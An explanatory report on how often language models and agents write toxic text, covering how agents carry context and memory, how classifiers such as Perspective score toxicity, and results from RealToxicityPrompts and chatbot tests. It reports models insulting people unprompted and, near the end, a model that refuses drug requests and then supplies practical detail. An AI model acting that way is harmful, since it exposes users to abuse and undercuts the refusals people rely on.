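# Toxic Text from Language Models, and Whether Agents Absorb Toxicity from What They Read

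## What are language models, agents and toxic text?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. The models learn from enormous quantities of human writing, some of it abusive, and they sometimes produce insults, slurs and threats. Researchers call this toxic text, and many studies since 2020 have measured how often models write it. Nearly all of those studies give a model one prompt and score one answer. But models now also run as agents, which read and answer people and other programs for weeks without a human writing each prompt. This raises the question of whether the abuse an agent reads makes it more abusive later.

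If a user pastes a page of insults into a chatbot and asks for an answer in the same spirit, the pasted text and the request explain an insulting reply. It can be harder to explain why an agent insults someone. Suppose an agent that runs a social network account was civil last week, has since read several hundred hostile posts, and today insults a stranger under a neutral post about tomato plants. Nothing in that post explains the insult, so either the hostile posts are still affecting the agent, or it would have written the insult anyway. To tell which, we need to know what a model can retain from one day to the next, which is surprisingly little on its own.

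### How a language model continues text

In the first stage of training, developers give the model the opening of a document, such as a novel, a news article or a web forum thread, and the model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word). When the prediction is poor, the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set how strongly the units of its network affect one another. This stage takes weeks or months and covers billions or trillions of examples, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI. The result is a base model, which only continues text.

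To write, the model gives a probability to every token that could come next. Software draws one, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again. In symbols, the model supplies

*p*(next token | context, weights)

where the context is all the text the model has in front of it at that moment. Only two things stand to the right of the bar. Anything that changes what a model tends to write, the settings of the random draw aside, has to change one of them.

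A language model needs more than grammar to predict human writing well. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) give the example of a base model continuing a story about Linda, who wants a reference from her former colleague David, not knowing that he wants the same job. In the model's continuation, David weighs friendship against ambition and writes a lukewarm reference. To write this, they argue, the model needs some representation of what David wants. They call the characters a model can simulate this way personas, and they note that continuing a forum discussion means simulating its participants, including their writing styles, which presumably applies to rude participants too.

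A chatbot is a base model that developers have steered towards one persona, a helpful assistant. Text alone can do some of the steering. In 2021 Askell and colleagues put fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant before the user's question, and the base model continued in the same manner without any change to its weights. Developers now also train the base model further, which changes its weights to make helpful answers more likely and harmful ones less likely. The result is called an aligned model, though "aligned" describes the aim of the training and doesn't guarantee that it succeeded. Marks and colleagues think this later training mostly settles which character the model plays. If they are right, an aligned model is less likely to write an abusive character but still can, though they say they are unsure how complete their account is.

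A chatbot's context usually begins with a system prompt, a block of instructions from whoever runs the service. The messages so far come next, along with any documents or search results the software has added. The operator can also use the system prompt to assign a persona. On Chirper.ai, a social network where every account is an AI agent, human creators write a description of each agent's personality and interests, and the agent then posts on its own.

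Small changes in context can greatly change a model's tone. *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents* (2025) tested models that wrote replies in the role of particular social-media users. Few replies were toxic when the prompt included none of the user's past comments. Adding some of those comments, without retraining the models, made toxic replies more common, and Gemini models in particular often exceeded the human level of toxicity.

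### What makes a model an agent

Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, describes agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop" in *Effective context engineering for AI agents*. A tool is an action that the model can request in writing and that other software carries out, such as running a web search or publishing a comment. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* has a stricter definition, in which an agent makes plans, adapts over several steps with uncertain outcomes, and acts on its surroundings with little or no human oversight. An account that only comments on other accounts' posts fits Anthropic's definition easily and the Singapore definition less well. Planning hardly matters for toxicity, but it does matter that no human chooses what goes into the context each time, because much of that text then comes from strangers.

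Scaffolding is developers' term for the software around the model. On a social network, the scaffolding might fetch a few recent posts and place them in the context below the system prompt, together with any notes it has kept from earlier. It then calls the model, publishes the comment the model returns, perhaps saves a record of the exchange, and discards the rest. An hour later, it builds a new context and repeats the process.

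This discarding is easy to overlook because a chat window gives the impression of a partner who remembers. *Using the Messages API*, Anthropic's instructions for developers who build on Claude, describes the interface as stateless by default, so the developer sends the whole history again with every request to continue a conversation. Developers can write Claude's earlier replies in that history themselves. They can therefore add a rude exchange that never happened or remove one that did, and the model will continue from whatever text it receives. A newer option, still in beta, lets Anthropic's servers keep the conversation until five minutes after the last request, but this only stores text and doesn't change the model.

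Between two calls, an unchanged model carries over only what the surrounding system stores and feeds back. With the same weights and context, it produces the same probabilities whether the agent spent the week reading hostile posts or gardening posts. If the hostile week contributed to the insult under the tomato post, then either the scaffolding put some trace of that week back into the context or somebody changed the weights.

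An agent's memory is text that the system stores and puts back into a later context. Some systems keep full transcripts. Others summarise them, because a context has limited room and, according to Anthropic, models recall details less accurately as it fills up. Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, has the model condense a long history, then continues from the summary and the five files it opened most recently. Agents can also write notes to files outside the context and load them later. A Claude model playing Pokémon used such notes to keep running tallies over thousands of game steps and to resume its plans after each context reset.

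Outside observers often cannot see whether an agent has a memory or what that memory contains. Coppolillo, Luceri and Ferrara (2026), in *Harm in AI-Driven Societies*, collected more than ten million posts and comments from Chirper.ai but could not see what any agent there had stored.

### What counts as toxic text

The usual definition of toxic text comes from the moderation of online comments. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) defines toxicity as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable speech that may make the other person withdraw from the conversation, and adds that it is complex and subjective. Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, quote much the same definition from Perspective, Google's toxicity classifier. Most measurements of toxicity in online comments use Perspective, which closes at the end of 2026.

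If toxicity is defined by how people would react to a text, people have to judge which texts are toxic, and they disagree. In the 1.25 million news comments that Yue and Vance analyse, a comment counts as toxic when at least half of its raters (usually four) call it toxic or very toxic, and 7.6 percent of the comments meet that standard. Studies of language models seldom have raters for every text, so they mostly use a classifier, a program that gives each text a score between 0 and 1. They count a text as toxic if it scores above a chosen threshold.

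Text can be toxic without containing a rude word. *Guardians and Offenders* (2025), a survey of harmful output, includes both explicit abuse, such as profanity and slurs, and implicit hostility expressed through sarcasm, euphemism or metaphor. A reader who knows the people involved may recognize an insult in a remark that a stranger would take for a compliment.

Text can also do harm without being toxic, and most of these other harms don't depend on tone. A chatbot can politely invent a court ruling or explain how to make a poison, and it can write friendly job references that are slightly less warm for women than for men. Toxic text can also be true, as in "Paris is the capital of France, you idiot." Bias is the hardest of the other harms to separate from toxicity, because a slur against an ethnic group is both toxic and biased. *Detoxification for LLM* even lists bias among the marks of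 toxic text.

Surveys of AI safety treat toxicity as its own topic but classify it differently. In *Large Language Model Safety*, Shi, Shen and colleagues (2024) group it with social bias and privacy as a failure to match human values, and put misinformation and weapons under misuse. In *A Survey on Responsible LLMs*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2025) class it as malicious use, in which people elicit it on purpose. Toxic text can arise with or without deliberate prompting. A model shows default toxicity when it writes an insult although the prompt neither contains nor requests one, and prompted toxicity when it writes one because of the prompt's tone, examples, assigned persona or instructions.

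The meaning of "toxic" can change within one study. Coppolillo and colleagues score the agents' comments with Detoxify, a classifier for abusive language. They used another language model to check whether each creator's description of an agent asked for toxicity, but their question to that model also covered conspiracy theories and sexual content. An agent told to flirt could therefore count as having toxic instructions without insulting anyone.

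### Where an effect of exposure could sit

Exposure means the toxic text an agent has read. That text could affect later writing through the agent's current context, memory or weights.

The current context is the simplest case. In a long chat, each new request includes the abuse from twenty messages ago, which can affect the next answer for as long as it stays in the context. Much of what looks like contagion may just be mirroring, which means matching the tone of the text one is answering. People show the same pattern. In the news comments, Yue and Vance find that a reply to a toxic comment is 2.39 times as likely to be toxic as a reply to a non-toxic one (1.63 times if a single rater judges each comment). These figures don't measure whether the people who wrote those replies were ruder the next day.

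Memory also acts through the context, but it lasts beyond the conversation it came from. If the scaffolding has saved a hostile thread, it may load that thread again when the agent later works on something unrelated, such as tomato plants. By then, the saved text may look harmless. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents*, imagine a summary that reads "the discussion has become heated, with participants expressing strong disagreement". That summary contains no insult, but it still gives the model a hostile context.

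A model's weights change only through training, so reading hostile posts does not change them unless someone later trains the model on those posts or on the agent's replies to them. Such training is plausible, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes further training of deployed models as a common way to keep them up to date. Coppolillo and colleagues also name AI-only platforms as a possible source of training data. An effect in the weights would not depend on hostile text in the context, and it would reach every agent that runs on the new version, including agents that had never read a hostile post.

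Wang, Goyal and colleagues use a similar division into transcript, memory summary and what they call parametric bias, which is the model's existing tendency to match the tone of a hostile context. The term refers to the model's parameters, or weights, but it does not imply that exposure has changed them, and exposure never does in their experiments on how toxicity spreads.

Researchers have not settled on a name for what may have happened to the tomato agent. Coppolillo and colleagues use the term "toxicity adoption". They mainly observe whether agents write toxic comments on toxic posts, and whether agents that have replied to more of these posts are more likely to have written something toxic. Wang, Goyal and colleagues use the terms "contamination" and "propagation". They say toxicity propagates when agents with neutral instructions write more toxic messages after a hostile participant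 joins a discussion than after a constructive one does.

Mirroring alone could satisfy either description. This report uses "absorbed toxicity", a term that doesn't come from these papers, in a narrower sense to mean a raised tendency to write toxic text that is caused by toxic text the agent read earlier and is still present when the agent is answering something else. Coppolillo and colleagues leave open whether the agents on Chirper.ai recover after reading friendlier text for a while.

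## How is toxicity scored, and how far can the scores be trusted?

When a study that relies on a classifier finds that a model has become more toxic, it usually means that more of the model's texts scored above the chosen threshold. That count can rise because the model is writing more abuse, but also because someone lowered the threshold, drew more outputs or changed the classifier.

### How a text gets its score

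Perspective API is a free online service that scores comments for toxicity. Google's unit Jigsaw launched it in 2017. Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* also lists scores for insults, threats, profanity and a few other attributes, in eighteen languages.

The scores come from a neural network trained on human ratings. *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) describes an early version that learned from comments on Wikipedia, the *New York Times* and other news sites. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes its successor. Jigsaw first trained that network to fill in missing stretches of text, using an equal mix of web pages and a collection of about 4.6 billion comments and messages. It then trained the network on 38 million records that people had labelled for toxicity, heavily skewed towards English.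 The network takes in single bytes instead of whole words, which makes it harder to hide an insult by misspelling it.

According to Perspective's documentation, as a user quotes it on GitHub, a score of 0.8 for a comment such as "You are an idiot" is supposed to mean that eight in ten people would perceive it as toxic. The score therefore predicts how many readers would find a comment toxic, not how severe the comment is. For that reason, *How Growing Toxicity Manifests* (2025), a study of posts about US immigration, had a language model rate severity from 1 to 5.

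Even as a prediction the score can run high. In the survey behind *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, only half of the participants agreed when Perspective rated content 90 percent likely to be toxic. Part of the reason may be the way Jigsaw set the scale. According to Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, it normalised the scores on a collection in which half the comments were toxic, and very few real forums are like that. Suppose a score *s* is the correct probability for such a collection. In a forum where only a share *b* of comments is toxic, Bayes' rule gives

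P(toxic) = *sb* / (*sb* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *b*))

For the news comments in the last section, *b* is 7.6 percent, so a comment with a score of 0.9 would have about a 43 percent chance of being toxic. This assumes that toxic comments look alike in both places and that harmless comments do too, which is only roughly true. Gehman and colleagues read the score directly as the probability that a text is toxic.

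Detoxify does a similar job but runs on the researcher's own computer. Laura Hanu built it at the company Unitary from data that Jigsaw had released for three public competitions. According to Unitary's documentation page, *unbiased-toxic-roberta*, the "original" model learned from Wikipedia comments, the "unbiased" model from Civil Comments (the news comments that Yue and Vance analyse) and the "multilingual" model from both. Up to ten people rated each comment as very toxic, toxic, hard to say or not toxic. Since Jigsaw supplied the data and the definitions, using Detoxify to confirm Perspective results is not really an independent check.

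OpenAI's moderation classifier scores text in thirteen categories, which are listed in *Moderation*, OpenAI's guide for developers. None of them is toxicity, though harassment and hate come closest. The classifier returns a confidence between 0 and 1 for each category and an overall flag. Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, explain that harmful text is rare in ordinary traffic, so OpenAI trained an earlier version with active learning, which picks out useful examples for people to label. Performance differs between categories. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) gives 0.832 for harassment, 0.790 for hate and 0.637 for threatening harassment, on a measure that reaches 1 when every harmful text ranks above every harmless one. *Moderation* also warns that a refusal can set off a flag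 if it discusses harmful content, so a study that counts flags may count some polite refusals.

More and more studies use a general-purpose language model to judge toxicity. The researcher writes a prompt that defines toxicity, adds the text, and asks for a label or a rating. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, tested ten models with three prompts and four rating scales on 521 sentences, each of which fifteen people had rated from 1 to 7. The average judge design differed from the human average by 0.16 points, while the classifiers Detoxify and Perspective scored 1.03 and 0.82 points too low. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the classifiers because it treats the probability that a sentence is toxic as a rating of how toxic it is. When the scale ran from −3 to 3, the language models rated the sentences 0.31 points too high on average,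 perhaps because they interpreted zero as "neutral" rather than as the middle of the scale.

### From single scores to a figure for a model

A model can answer the same prompt politely twenty times and then rudely, so one output per prompt is little evidence of how toxic the model is. Gehman and colleagues split each of 100,000 sentences from the web in half, gave models the first halves as prompts, and sampled *k* = 25 continuations for each. They then calculated two figures that later studies have used widely.

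Expected maximum toxicity is the highest of the *k* scores for a prompt, averaged over all prompts. Toxicity probability is the share of prompts for which at least one of the *k* continuations scores 0.5 or more. If *s*₁ to *s*ₖ are the scores for one prompt, then

expected maximum toxicity = average over prompts of max(*s*₁, …, *s*ₖ)

toxicity probability = share of prompts with max(*s*₁, …, *s*ₖ) ≥ 0.5

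Both figures describe the worst of 25 attempts, and people often misread them as describing a typical one. Let *p* be the chance that a single output is toxic. The chance that it isn't toxic is 1 − *p*, and the chance that *n* independent outputs are all clean is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. So the chance of at least one toxic output is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Suppose a model has a toxicity probability of 50 percent over 25 samples. If *p* is the share of its outputs that are toxic, then (1 − *p*)²⁵ = 0.5, which gives *p* = 1 − 0.5^(1/25), or only about 2.7 percent. The same model would have a toxicity probability of 13 percent over five samples and 94 percent over a hundred.

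This calculation treats every prompt as equally risky. Real prompts differ in risk, so the share of toxic outputs has to be higher than 2.7 percent to give the same toxicity probability. In the extreme case, half of the prompts always produce abuse and the other half never do, so the toxicity probability and the share of toxic outputs are both 50 percent. The 2.7 percent is therefore a minimum, and if a study publishes only the toxicity probability, readers can't work out the actual share. The toxic fraction avoids this problem because it is the share of all outputs that count as toxic. HELM, a large benchmark that compares language models, uses it as its main toxicity measure, according to *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023).

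Expected maximum toxicity also grows with the number of samples, since each new sample can raise the maximum but never lower it. When Gehman and colleagues had GPT-2 write without a prompt, it was 0.44 over 25 samples and 0.65 over 100.

The formula matters even more for agents than for benchmarks, because some agents write far more than others. If each comment independently has a one in a thousand chance of being toxic, an agent that writes ten comments has a 1 percent chance of ever writing a toxic one, and an agent that writes a thousand has a 63 percent chance. Agents that write more have probably also read more hostile posts, so a study that measures whether agents have *ever* been toxic will find that exposure and toxicity are correlated even if exposure has no effect.

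### What the threshold does

Gehman and colleagues collected 25,000 sentences from each quarter of Perspective's scale. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same sentences with Perspective in February 2023. The table shows the share that counts as toxic at several thresholds, calculated from their counts.

| A sentence counts as toxic if its score is | Original scores (2020) | New scores (2023) |
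|---|---|---|
| 0.25 or more | 75% | 51% |
| 0.5 or more | 50% | 25% |
| 0.75 or more | 25% | 5% |
| in the top tenth | 10% | 10% |

With the newer scores, a researcher can report half, a quarter, or one in twenty of these sentences as toxic, depending on the threshold chosen. Most work with Perspective uses 0.5. When a user asked, Detoxify's developers suggested starting at 0.7 and said the choice depends on which kind of error a project can better tolerate.

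A fixed threshold of 0.1 would label more than half of the sentences in each column toxic. By Perspective's definition, a score of 0.1 means that one person in ten would call the text toxic. Such a low threshold can still be useful for aligned models that hardly ever reach 0.5, because it picks up small shifts in tone. But it also labels as toxic a lot of text that few people would call abusive, so the result is weak evidence about insults and threats.

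The last row of the table can't change, because if researchers call the top tenth of a corpus toxic, one text in ten is toxic whether the corpus comes from a gardening club or a hate forum. In the gardening club, the threshold might be 0.04, and the posts labelled toxic might be complaints about pests. Coppolillo and colleagues use this kind of threshold on Chirper.ai. It can show whether some agents write more of the highest-scoring comments than others do, but not how much abuse there is. If researchers recompute it every month, it also can't show whether toxicity rises or falls across the whole network.

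### Where the scores go wrong

A set of slides by Jigsaw shows a naively trained classifier wrongly giving the sentence "The Gay and Lesbian Film Festival starts today" a toxicity score of 0.82. Google's *Pinpointing the Bias* traces such errors to the training data, in which most comments that mentioned certain identities were toxic, so the network learned to associate the words themselves with toxicity. Jigsaw published the problem and ran a public competition to reduce it, which led to Detoxify's "unbiased" model. Hartmann and colleagues cite later studies in which Perspective still flagged LGBTQIA+ content and African-American English too often. They also cite an abusive Hindi word that scored 0.10, while the same insult in English scored 0.97.

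Classifiers also rely heavily on swear words. Unitary warns that Detoxify will probably score a comment containing profanity as toxic whatever the author meant, even when it is self-deprecating. Hostility without rude words tends to go undetected. *Lost in Moderation* (2025), an audit of five commercial moderation services, reviews evidence that Perspective had trouble with implicit antisemitism and often mislabeled replies arguing against hate as hateful. If an aligned model turns sarcastic or cold instead of swearing, the scores may barely change.

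Language models could in principle handle such cases better because they can use context and follow a definition, but results so far are mixed. In *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026), a model agreed with human labels on 788 of 900 newly generated texts. It wrongly called 58 texts hateful and missed 19 hateful ones. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) tested how models judge slurs that the targeted groups have reclaimed, and found low agreement with people. Adding definitions to the prompt improved some judgments and worsened others, and often led models to restate the definition without applying it.

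Yue and Vance found a stranger fault, and it bears directly on studies of conversations. Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 5.5 called the reply "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic. When they replaced "you" with "they", it called the reply not toxic. Among news comments that human raters considered harmless, Haiku flagged 12 percent of those without a "you" and 51 percent of those with four or more. For a single human rater the figures were 6 and 10 percent. All seven language models in the study had this bias to some degree. Replies deep in a thread address someone more often, so by Haiku's labels toxicity rose by 0.93 percentage points with each level of reply, whereas by the human labels it fell slightly. (Haiku did not have this bias on conversations between people and chatbots.)

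An error like this does more harm than one that affects all texts equally. Let *t* be the true share of toxic texts, *r* the share of those that the tool catches, and *f* the share of harmless texts that it flags by mistake. The measured share is then

*rt* + *f*(1 − *t*) = *f* + (*r* − *f*)*t*

When an agent's comments are compared before and after a hostile week, the measured change in toxicity is the true change multiplied by (*r* − *f*), provided *r* and *f* stay the same. This number lies between 0 and 1 for any useful tool, so the errors make a real change look smaller but cannot produce a change where there is none. A false change can appear if *f* differs between the two periods. For example, an agent might post announcements before the hostile week and argue with people after it, while staying civil throughout. The later comments would contain more "you", and a judge like Haiku would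 wrongly report a rise in toxicity.

Good overall agreement with human labels doesn't rule this out. When Yue and Vance had models flag exactly as many comments as people did, Haiku agreed with the human labels better than Google's model Gemma. Yet Haiku's labels showed toxicity rising with reply depth, while Gemma's and the human labels showed it falling. Yue and Vance suggest checking the specific result instead of the tool, by having people label a sample of the comments and using those labels to correct the estimate. In their tests, a thousand human labels were enough to rule out Haiku's false trend, a small number for a study that rests on millions of machine labels.

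Toxicity scores also depend on the benchmark, the standard set of prompts and scoring rules that researchers use to compare models. Gugg, Niederländer and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Sea of LLM Evaluation*, ran five models on four safety benchmarks and then changed the task from answering the prompt to summarising it. On the toxic prompts from *RealToxicityPrompts*, the share of outputs that Perspective scored at 0.5 or more rose for four of the five models, for example from 3 to 18 percent for GPT-3.5 Turbo. They take this as a sign of weak safety behaviour under a new task. It is at least as likely that the scores rose because an accurate summary of an insult often contains the insult, and Perspective scores the words regardless of who is speaking. The same problem will affect the scores of any agent that summarises its conversations.

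Gugg and colleagues also had GPT-4o rewrite the prompts in the vocabulary of finance, sports, social media or chemical engineering, and Perspective then flagged fewer of the models' answers. They conclude that technical vocabulary hides toxicity from the classifier, though the models may also have answered more mildly.

Finally, they compared the four benchmarks' classifiers on the same outputs. Most pairs had a Cohen's kappa below 0.20, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Some low agreement is expected, because one classifier detects refusals and another detects compliance with harmful requests, and neither needs to match a toxicity score. Perspective and a hate speech classifier are more comparable, and their kappa ranged from 0.08 to 0.33 depending on the benchmark. Detectors also agree only weakly on real chats.

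### Silent updates and the end of Perspective

The two columns of the table above cover the same sentences but differ because Jigsaw retrained Perspective between 2020 and 2023. Of the prompts cut from those sentences, 21,744 counted as toxic under the original scores and only 11,676 under the new ones. Pozzobon and colleagues found that Jigsaw announced some updates in an online group but told users it could not announce them all.

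Published comparisons changed as a result. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the stored outputs of 37 models in HELM, which was then about six months old, OpenAI's text-curie-001 went from 35th to 23rd least toxic, although its outputs were the same. For one method of making models less toxic, the expected maximum toxicity fell from 33.2 to 23.6 percent within months of publication. Newer versions of Perspective mostly gave lower scores, so anyone who compared a new model's score with an old published one would have credited the model with some of the change in the tool. Researchers who follow agents for months can make the same mistake if they score each post on the day it appears. They can avoid it by scoring all the posts at the end with one version.

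Jigsaw announced in its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* that it will keep Perspective running only until December 31, 2026, and will not help users move to another tool. The reason it gives is that AI has advanced and demand for a separate tool of this kind has fallen. Hartmann and colleagues count 241 papers that use or study Perspective, 61 of which use it to evaluate language models. After the shutdown, researchers will no longer be able to check those scores by running the texts through Perspective again.

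Hartmann and colleagues name no successor but set out ten requirements for one, five technical and five about who runs it. The technical requirements would address most of the faults above. Every result should identify a fixed version of the tool, and the score should take into account the speaker, the target and the earlier conversation, and reflect how much people disagree. The tool's makers should state what it measures and where that stops applying, and should test each language separately. Hartmann and colleagues also want the tool to be open to outside audit, independent of the companies whose models it evaluates, and funded by several institutions so that no single one can end it. They think no existing classifier has both fixed versions and a proper statement of what it measures. They criticise OpenAI for offering its classifier under a single name while the model behind that name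 can change, although OpenAI's *Moderations*, the technical reference for developers, also lists a dated version that users can select.

For now, Hartmann and colleagues recommend human labels where possible, or calibrated classifiers that anyone can download and keep. Studies that use a language model as the judge should publish its settings and instructions. Hartmann and colleagues have also released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million short texts from 77 datasets. Researchers can run a new classifier on these texts to see how its scores relate to Perspective's. Without such a link, it would be hard to compare a toxicity rate measured on agents in 2027 with one measured on GPT-2 in 2020.

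## How often do models write toxic text when nobody asks for it?

If an agent insults a stranger under a post about tomato plants, the simplest explanation is that its model occasionally insults people without provocation. How often this happens varies greatly between models. The best-known figure comes from base models that are now at least six years old, which produced toxic text at least once in 25 attempts for about half of non-toxic prompts. For an agent running today, the more relevant figure is how often a single output from an aligned model is toxic, but developers publish little about that.

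### The RealToxicityPrompts experiment

Gehman and colleagues took their sentences from a large public collection of English web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Toxic sentences are rare on the web, so they made sure that half of their 100,000 sentences scored 0.5 or more for toxicity. They scored the two halves of each sentence separately. The first halves, which served as prompts, averaged about twelve tokens, and 21,744 of them counted as toxic and 77,272 as non-toxic.

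Half of the sentences were toxic but only 22 percent of the prompts were, because the offensive words were usually in only one half of a sentence. At least 27,000 of the non-toxic prompts, more than a third, must therefore be the openings of toxic sentences. A model that finishes such a sentence roughly as its writer did will produce something toxic, so the "non-toxic" prompts are much riskier than sentence openings picked at random from the web.

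The experiment covered four base models, or five counting CTRL twice. GPT-1, which OpenAI trained on books, has 117 million weights. The small version of GPT-2 used here is about the same size but was trained on web pages. GPT-3 was trained on web pages, books and Wikipedia and has 175 billion weights, about 1,500 times as many as GPT-1. CTRL accepts a control word that sets the kind of text it writes, and Gehman and colleagues ran it once in a web mode and once in a Wikipedia mode.

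Each output was at most twenty tokens long. The software drew each token from the most probable candidates, which together made up 90 percent of the probability. This excluded very unlikely tokens but still gave a different text each time.

Gehman and colleagues first had the models write with no prompt, only a start-of-text marker. They collected 10,000 outputs per model and repeatedly drew samples from that pool. For all five models, the expected maximum toxicity passed 0.5 within 100 outputs, and for most it passed 0.9 within 1,000. GPT-1 reached high scores fastest, although it was trained on books, and CTRL in its Wikipedia mode had clearly the lowest scores.

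Without a prompt, GPT-2 had a 33 percent chance of producing at least one toxic text in 25. Because every text starts from the same empty prompt, the risk doesn't vary by prompt, and the formula from the last section gives the actual share of toxic outputs instead of a minimum. That share is 1 − 0.67^(1/25), or about 1.6 percent, which means this 2019 base model wrote something Perspective classified as toxic about once in 60 tries.

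The figures were higher with prompts. The table gives the toxicity probability Gehman and colleagues measured over 25 outputs and the smallest share of single outputs that could produce that probability, calculated with the same formula.

| Model | Non-toxic prompts: at least one toxic output in 25 | Minimum share of single outputs | Toxic prompts: at least one toxic output in 25 | Minimum share of single outputs |
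|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | 60% | 3.6% | 90% | 8.8% |
| GPT-2 | 48% | 2.6% | 88% | 8.1% |
| GPT-3 | 50% | 2.7% | 87% | 7.8% |
| CTRL (web) | 50% | 2.7% | 85% | 7.3% |
| CTRL (Wikipedia) | 44% | 2.3% | 82% | 6.6% |

The expected maximum toxicity ranged from 0.49 to 0.58 for non-toxic prompts and from 0.71 to 0.78 for toxic ones. GPT-3 was no less toxic than GPT-2, despite being larger. Even the Wikipedia mode, which wrote little toxic text without a prompt, was nearly as toxic as the other models when completing half a sentence from the web.

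Language models do turn toxic on innocent prompts, and many later papers cite the first column of figures as evidence. The minimum shares give a better idea of what a user would have seen, which is mostly harmless text with something offensive every thirty or forty outputs. Offensive outputs would be somewhat more frequent if the risk is concentrated in certain prompts, as it probably is. Gehman and colleagues found 1,225 prompts for which all five models produced at least one output with a score of 0.9 or higher. Some of these prompts were toxic themselves, and the innocent-looking ones tended to contain an opening quotation mark or the start of a stock phrase such as "full of".

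The scores are also less certain for model outputs than for human writing. Three of the researchers judged 100 of GPT-2's outputs by hand and agreed with Perspective on 80 percent of them, compared with 88 percent for 100 web documents. Because toxic outputs are rare, even a small error rate can distort the results. If Perspective wrongly flagged just 1 percent of the harmless outputs, more than a third of a measured toxicity rate of 2.7 percent would be false alarms.

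### One output per prompt

*Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar, 2026) used the same benchmark and the same small GPT-2, mainly to test a method for making the model's output less toxic. It kept the twenty-token limit and the sampling method but generated only one continuation per prompt. Perspective gave 4.2 percent of the continuations a score of 0.5 or more.

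The 2020 experiment tested the same model, GPT-2, and got 48 percent on non-toxic prompts and 88 percent on toxic ones. Most of the difference comes from drawing one output instead of 25.

The 4.2 percent may cover only the non-toxic prompts or the whole benchmark. Surana and colleagues present it as the rate for non-toxic prompts, but they describe their material as mostly non-toxic, with toxic prompts included for challenge. The minimum shares above imply at least 2.6 percent for the non-toxic prompts alone and at least 3.8 percent for the whole benchmark, so 4.2 percent is compatible with both. Newer versions of Perspective also give lower scores, so the 2020 version might have flagged more of these continuations. The safest reading is that about one in 24 of GPT-2's continuations on this benchmark is toxic, and that some of the toxic ones may have followed toxic prompts.

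Comparing the two experiments gives some idea of how unevenly the risk is spread across prompts. If every prompt had the same 4.2 percent risk, 66 percent of them would yield at least one toxic output in 25. In the 2020 data, 57 percent of all prompts did. We'd expect a gap in this direction if some prompts repeatedly lead to toxic outputs and others almost never do. The comparison is rough, though, because of the change in Perspective.

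The replication was published in 2026 but tested a model from 2019, so it gives a better estimate for that model but doesn't show how often newer models write toxic text.

### Chatbots that answered harmless comments with abuse

Few people now use a language model to finish half a sentence from the web. In *Why So Toxic?*, Si, De Cristofaro and colleagues (2022) tested something closer to ordinary use. They sent real forum comments to two early chatbots, one at a time, and scored each comment and each reply with Perspective, again using a threshold of 0.5.

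Both chatbots were first trained on Reddit comments. The smaller, a version of BlenderBot with 90 million weights, was then trained on conversation datasets meant to make it engaging and a good listener. The larger, TwitterBot, had more than 700 million weights and was then trained on text from Twitter. The test comments came from four Reddit communities (on humour, films, politics and world news) and from 4chan's "Politically Incorrect" board, which is known for its toxicity. The software searched for a highly probable reply instead of drawing words at random, so each comment got one reply and the results are rates per output.

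Si and colleagues report the share of all exchanges in which a harmless comment drew a toxic reply. It is more useful to calculate, from their counts, the share of harmless comments that drew a toxic reply. On the Reddit communities, this ranged from 0.5 percent (BlenderBot on films) to 1.7 percent (TwitterBot on politics). On the 4chan board, it was 7.3 percent for BlenderBot and 3.7 percent for TwitterBot.

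Toxic comments were more dangerous in every case. On the 4chan board they drew a toxic reply 11.3 percent of the time from BlenderBot and 15.3 percent of the time from TwitterBot. But there were far fewer of them, since even on that board about 72 percent of the comments were non-toxic by Perspective's scores. As a result, 62 percent of BlenderBot's toxic replies there answered non-toxic comments. (The paper's introduction gives 5.21 percent as the share of toxic replies that non-toxic comments caused. In fact 5.21 percent is their share of all exchanges.)

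The Reddit result is probably strong evidence of default toxicity, but the 4chan result is more doubtful. Perspective has trouble detecting hostility that avoids rude words, so it could easily rate a calmly worded racist claim as harmless. Many of the supposedly harmless comments that drew abuse were about race, gender or politics, and some of the replies may have matched hostility in the comments that Perspective missed.

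Si and colleagues searched for harmless questions that provoke toxic replies, and found them more often than chance would suggest. Of the questions from their basic search, 23 percent drew toxic replies from TwitterBot, which was used in the search, and between 3 and 8 percent did so from three other chatbots that weren't. So a chatbot's default rate of toxicity also depends on who is choosing the questions. A rate measured on ordinary conversation won't hold for people who are trying to embarrass the chatbot, even if they stay polite.

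### What developers report about current models

The models behind today's chatbots and agents have been trained extensively not to write toxic text. Developers describe the tests they ran on a new model in a document called a system card. System cards contain many safety figures, but hardly any measure how often the model writes toxic text when nobody asks for it.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with different safeguards, covers harmful requests in sixteen policy areas and seven languages. The model responded harmlessly to 94.67 percent of them without a system prompt and to 99.53 percent on Anthropic's website, where the system prompt contains safety instructions. Every request was for something harmful, so these rates don't measure how often the model writes toxic text unprompted. A failure also need not be rude. Most of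 the increase in failures over Claude Opus 5 involved illegal drugs, where the model tended to refuse the explicit request and then supply practical detail anyway, often while discouraging drug use. Both rates combine all sixteen areas, so they don't show how the model handles hate or harassment in particular.

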